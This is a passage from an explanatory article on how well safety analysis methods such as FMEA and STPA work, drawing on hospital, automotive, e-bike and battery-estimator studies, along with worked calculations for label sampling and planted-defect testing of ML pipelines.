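The results may not apply to learned components. The students received documents describing what each system should do, whereas a pedestrian detector has no such complete description. All three systems were also controllers with sensors and feedback, which suits STPA's diagrams. Many faults in a training pipeline are gaps in the data, and an analyst who doesn't know the data may overlook them with any method. The comparison on a text-to-image pipeline did involve machine learning, but the same person led both analyses.

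*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot study at Google in which two engineers spent five months applying STPA part-time to the reliability of the company's services. According to this account, doing the analysis in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but it is a judgement about what would have happened, and engineers who already know about an incident can recognise its cause more easily. The account doesn't mention an FMEA of the same services.

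### Two hospital teams and the failures they missed

A more direct test compares an analysis with what later goes wrong, or with incidents that the analysts did not consult. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) did this in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*. A team at each of two English hospitals had carried out an FMEA of the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. A researcher who followed pharmacists on their rounds confirmed that both teams had described the main steps correctly.

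The teams agreed much less about what could go wrong. Each listed 50 potential failures, but only 17 were on both lists, so together they found 83.

The overlap gives a rough idea of how many failures both teams missed. Suppose the teams worked independently and every failure was equally easy to find. The second team found 17 of the first team's 50 failures, or 34 percent. If it also found 34 percent of all failures, the total is

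50 / 0.34 ≈ 147

and about 64 were on neither list. The true number could be higher, because obvious failures tend to appear on both lists and make the overlap look too large. It could also be lower if the teams sometimes described the same failure in different words.

Shebl and colleagues then searched three years of incident reports and found 22 that matched the scope of the FMEAs. Thirteen were of types that the teams had listed. Of the nine that neither team had listed, two concerned a prescription for the wrong route, such as a tablet instead of an injection, and seven concerned missed doses, the most frequently reported problem.

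The ratings did not match the reports well either. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month and gave most of them a severity of 5 to 7. Staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year and rated the harm as minor or absent. This mismatch is weaker evidence against the teams than the missed doses are, because staff probably don't report every incident. Shebl and colleagues also point out that a reporter knows what happened to the patient, while an FMEA team may imagine the worst outcome.

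The maker of a stop-sign detector could do the same test by collecting all the signs its cars missed in a year, finding the cause of each miss, and counting how many of the causes were already in the worksheet. The analysts should not see these cases beforehand, or the test will only measure how well they remember them.

Agreement between analysts is also uncertain for STPA. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that analysts may draw different control structure diagrams for the same system, and that the rest of the analysis depends on the diagram. The paper offers a procedure for drawing it and a minimum set of unsafe actions and causes to consider. Both should make analysts more consistent, but the paper did not test this.

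### Ratings that depend on the rater

Even people rating the same list of failures can disagree widely. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British radiotherapy centre separately scored 34 ways lung treatment could go wrong. For half of the failures, the scores for severity, occurrence or detection differed by more than five points on a ten-point scale. If one person rates a failure 10 × 3 × 4 and another rates it 10 × 9 × 4, the failure's RPN is 120 by the first rating and 360 by the second.

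The staff discussed these cases and agreed on a final score, as most FMEA teams do. The finished worksheet shows only that score, so a reader can't tell how far apart the raters were. For *A technology-specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, two physicists scored the failures independently, but the team did not formally record their differences. Keeping the original scores would take almost no effort, and an assessor could see from a wide spread which ratings need better evidence.

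Car safety engineers have the same difficulty with ASILs. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, asked 12 people with experience in the field to rate two hazardous events involving a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h and no steering wheel or pedals. In one event, the pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the other it brakes without cause.

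The participants worked in three groups. The groups rated the collision ASIL A, B and C, and the unneeded braking QM, A and B. The organisers then mixed the groups and repeated the exercise. This time two groups rated the collision ASIL C, but the third rated it QM.

For the last two rounds, the organisers gave everyone tables for choosing severity and controllability from measurements such as speed and distance. At first the groups disagreed as much as before, partly because they interpreted the tables differently. After another reshuffle, all three groups rated the unneeded braking ASIL A, but they still disagreed about the collision. The agreement on braking was partly a coincidence, because two groups had chosen a severity of S1 and the third S2, and differences in their other ratings offset this.

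Khastgir and colleagues provided no table for exposure because they expected everyone to choose E4, but the exposure ratings for the collision varied more than those for severity and controllability. This disagreement is hard to dismiss because the participants were experienced and had only two events to rate for a simple vehicle. However, twelve people in one workshop are too few to estimate how often ASILs differ in industry.

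Agreement was better for the SAFARI benchmark of industrial hazard analyses. Wu and colleagues first trained the annotators with shared definitions and difficult examples. Two safety engineers then independently reviewed each case, including its ratings, and agreed on about 90 percent of what they reviewed. Their task was easier than the workshop groups' because they were checking existing answers, and people often accept an answer that looks reasonable.

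Ratings suggested by a language model still need such checks. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews AI tools for FMEA and lists inconsistent severity, occurrence and detection ratings among the weaknesses of those based on language models.

High agreement doesn't prove that a rating is correct. Two engineers who have worked only in California could give the same wrong estimate of how often a car drives through snow.

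### When a simulation contradicts the engineer

The effects column of an FMEA contains predictions, which engineers can sometimes test by simulating the failures. Bombarda, Conti and colleagues did this for the motor controller of an electric bicycle in *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis* (2025). They began with 15 faults, such as a broken speed sensor, and dropped two that the controller's designer considered unrealistic. The designer predicted the effects of the remaining 13. The team then inserted those faults into a computer model of the bicycle and ran it.

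The simulation matched the designer's expectations for eight faults and differed for five. Three of the five show how varied the differences were.

| Fault | Expected effect | Simulated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the sensor for the motor's position | Very high currents, then the motor stops | The simulation stops with an error |
| Noise in the controller's output | Large oscillations in the currents | Slight oscillations |
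| Controller's output stuck at one value | The bicycle keeps accelerating | Speed alternates between very high and very low |

The last fault would matter most to a rider. In the simulation, the bicycle reached about 40 km/h, although motor assistance must stop at 25 km/h in most of Europe. It also slowed sharply without a command. An engineer who expected only acceleration might add a speed limiter and overlook the risk of the rider falling during sudden braking.

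Of the five predictions that differed, only the one for the position sensor was plainly wrong, and the designer was partly right about the other four. The position sensor prediction was wrong because the model of the electronics couldn't handle an invalid position. The team had found a bug in the model, and the real bicycle might behave differently. The result depends on one person's predictions for one product. If the 13 faults were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of differing predictions would run from about 14 to 68 percent.

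While discussing the simulated faults, the designer also thought of others, including battery degradation, that the design did not account for. Bombarda and colleagues simulated a remedy in which the controller switches to a second speed sensor when the first becomes too noisy, and the bicycle followed the desired speed again. But learning enough about the bicycle to choose realistic faults took them an estimated six months.

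### A stuck bit in a battery-charge estimator

*Fault injection* means deliberately putting a fault into a system to see what happens. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, used it on a learned component that estimates how full a car's battery is. If the estimate is too low, the car may keep charging a full battery, which can then overheat, release gas into the passenger compartment or catch fire.

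The component is a neural network that makes each estimate from 300 successive readings of the battery's voltage, current and temperature. Skoglund and colleagues used data recorded at 25 °C and a network that other researchers had trained on public data from battery tests.

A computer stores each reading as 64 bits. In each run, the team fixed one bit of one input at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge of the battery to simulate a hardware fault, then compared the network's estimates with those from the undamaged data. The team tested 62 of the 64 bits in each of the three inputs at both values, which makes 62 × 3 × 2 = 372 combinations.

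Faults in most bits hardly mattered because those bits affect only the last digits of a number, but faults in the bits that set its order of magnitude could make the estimates badly wrong. Voltage faults caused the largest errors, followed by current faults and then temperature faults.

The effect also depended on how full the battery was. The software scales all inputs to values between 0 and 1. When the scaled voltage is 0.8, the eleventh bit is already 1, so nothing changes if it sticks at 1. When the voltage is 0.4, the bit should be 0, and the same fault turns 0.4 into 1.6. In the experiment, this fault began to disturb the estimates when the charge fell below about 44 percent, so it would have seemed harmless if tested only on a full battery.

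The size of the input error also did not predict its effect on the estimates. Sticking bits at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the other inputs, but the temperature faults changed the estimates least. Skoglund and colleagues suggest that this is because the network weights its inputs differently. The test data came from a single room temperature, so the results may understate the importance of temperature faults. A network that gives temperature little weight might do badly in winter, when a battery behaves differently.

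The results can support several parts of the safety argument, including why the car must detect stuck bits and how it should do so. A range check would reject 1.6, because the scaled value cannot exceed 1. But if the eleventh bit sticks at 0, a voltage of 0.8 becomes 0.2, which is within the range. To detect this error, the car would need to compare the voltage with another source, such as a second sensor.

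The experiment does not fully cover the most dangerous effect. Skoglund and colleagues measured the size of the errors but not their direction. An estimate 20 points too low could lead to overcharging, while one 20 points too high might leave the driver stranded, so the safety argument needs separate figures for the two. The data also covered only discharging, although a wrong estimate is most likely to make the battery overheat during charging.

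The proposed design has a simpler, conventional program that monitors the voltage and temperature and can block a dangerous estimate. The team has not yet tested this monitor. If the sensor outputs a wrong voltage, both the monitor and the network will receive it. Unless the monitor has its own sensor, it gives independent protection only against faults that arise after the signal splits.

These faults imitate broken hardware, so the experiment provides little evidence about mistakes in training. Engineers can use the analysis of test results described in ISO/PAS 8800 to trace a bad estimate back to such mistakes.

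### How many labels to check

If a process FMEA lists wrong labels as a failure mode and "inspect a random sample" as the control, the team needs to know how large the sample should be.

Let p be the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset. A label drawn at random is correct with probability 1 − p, so the probability that n labels are all correct is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the labels are wrong, this is 0.99ⁿ. The team wants a dataset that bad to pass the inspection at most 5 percent of the time:

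0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The team therefore has to check 299 labels and find no errors to be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. The same formula gave the figure of roughly 600 stop signs needed to show a miss rate below 0.5 percent. The size of the dataset hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

If the team finds one error, it can't simply correct that label and claim the same result, which would have required a sample of 473 with at most one error. It also can't keep drawing new samples until one is clean, because a dataset with 1 percent wrong labels passes each inspection about 5 percent of the time but has a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten.

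The people who check the labels also make mistakes. If they notice only 80 percent of the wrong labels, an actual error rate of 1 percent looks like 0.8 percent to them, and the sample has to grow to 373.

A larger problem is that the dangerous errors may be concentrated in a small group. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 labels, of which 500 are for overgrown stop signs, and the labellers marked all 500 as "other sign". If the other labels are correct, the error rate is 0.5 percent, which is within the 1 percent limit, but the detector will learn to ignore overgrown stop signs. A random sample of 299 labels has a 22 percent chance of missing all 500 errors. The team should therefore draw a separate sample from each group that matters for safety. With 299 labels per group, ten large groups would require 2,990.

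Sampling also can't reveal images that nobody collected, such as the pedestrian detector's missing winter scenes.

### Planting defects on purpose

A team can measure how well its inspectors detect mistakes by planting some for them to find, which gives it a much better basis for a detection rating than opinion does. For example, it could change 100 correct labels to wrong ones in a copy of the dataset and have people inspect the whole copy without telling them which labels it changed. If they find 80 of the 100, the estimated detection rate is 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 71 to 87 percent.

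The result also helps estimate how many original mistakes remain. Suppose the inspectors find 40 wrong labels that the team did not plant. If they find original mistakes at the same 80% rate as planted ones, there were about 40 / 0.8 = 50 original mistakes, so about 10 remain.

That assumption often fails. A stop sign labelled "pedestrian" is much easier to notice than a box that is ten pixels too narrow. If the labelling instructions were wrong, inspectors who follow them will accept the mistake every time. The planted defects should therefore resemble those in the worksheet, and the team should calculate a detection rate for each kind.

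Planted defects can also test the final evaluation of the model. The team could remove all the night images from a copy of the training data, train a second model on the rest, and run the usual release test. If the score drops from 0.93 to 0.91 and the limit is 0.90, the defective model passes. The release test would not have prevented this failure, so the failure's detection rating should be close to 10. Each defect requires an additional training run, and the team has to make sure that nobody installs the defective model in a car.

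The idea comes from *mutation testing*, in which programmers make small changes to a program and check whether their tests detect them. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) mentions versions of it for neural networks. Skoglund and colleagues also plan to train their battery estimator on data with faults, but their aim is to find out whether the network becomes more robust.

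### Which measurements reveal which defects

Sahu and Carlan tried several measurements on a stop-sign classifier and on a model that marks railway tracks in images. Their stop-sign data came from the German benchmark, which has no snow label. The classifier missed 3.33 percent of stop signs in the original test images and 32.6 percent after they added artificial snow.

The railway example shows how a good coverage score can mislead. Each image had labels for its contents, such as "sky" and "fence", and the score was the share of possible label pairs that occurred together in at least one image. It came to 712 out of 714, or more than 99 percent. But the test images showed only sunny, cloudy or rainy weather, and fog was not on the list of labels, so its absence did not lower the score. After Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog, the overlap between the predicted and the true areas fell from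 57.7 to 43.9 percent.

A single image is also enough for a pair to count as covered, so the measurement is the same whether a dataset has one picture of a person on a track in the rain or 1,000.

Another measurement identifies combinations of activity inside the network that the test images never produce. When Sahu and Carlan altered images to produce the missing combinations, the classifier missed 98.33 percent of the stop signs. The altered images may not resemble anything on a road, so somebody has to check whether such inputs can occur where the vehicle operates, as Sahu and Carlan point out for other artificial attacks.

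They also added a monitor that rejects unfamiliar images. The classifier missed only 7.9 percent of the stop signs in the snowy images that the monitor accepted. This improvement helps little if the monitor rejects most snowy images and the car has no other way to find the signs.

| Measurement | Can reveal | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of labels | Wrong labels throughout the data | Missing images; errors in a small group |
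| Coverage of label pairs | Listed conditions that never occur together | Conditions that nobody listed |
| Artificial snow, fog or noise | Sensitivity to that disturbance | Effects that real weather has and the artificial version lacks |
| Activity inside the network | Combinations that the tests never produce | Whether these combinations occur on the road |
| Monitor for unfamiliar images | Inputs unlike the training data | Familiar-looking images that the model gets wrong |

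An FMEA team can use such a table to check its controls. For example, if the failure mode is a missing season and the control is label coverage, the team should make sure the list of labels includes seasons.

### The missing evidence from the field

There appears to be no published evidence from 2025 or 2026 that a process FMEA reduced failures of a learned component in use. The accounts of the ML FMEA don't compare failures on the road with and without it.

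Organisations may also fail to finish the analyses they plan. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, hospital staff proposed 19 processes for FMEA over six months and completed eight of the analyses. Seven of the others failed because the participants had no time.

Serious failures are too rare for a simple comparison of failure counts before and after an analysis is introduced. Suppose a fleet has ten in the year before a manufacturer introduces process FMEA and five in the year after, with the same amount of driving. Even if the underlying failure rate hadn't changed, chance would split 15 failures at least this unevenly about 30 percent of the time. The manufacturer will also have changed its model, its sensors and the roads the fleet drives on, so it couldn't be sure what caused the improvement.

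An experiment with planted faults would be more practical. Researchers could write a detailed description of a training pipeline with ten known faults, such as a season missing from the data and a test set that shares its signs with the training set. They could then give it to 20 teams of engineers. Half would use the ML FMEA worksheet, and the rest would review the pipeline in their usual way. Because the researchers would know every planted fault, they could calculate what share each team found, which was not possible in the Stuttgart experiment. They would have to choose faults that are not already printed in the worksheet, or the teams using it would have an unfair advantage.
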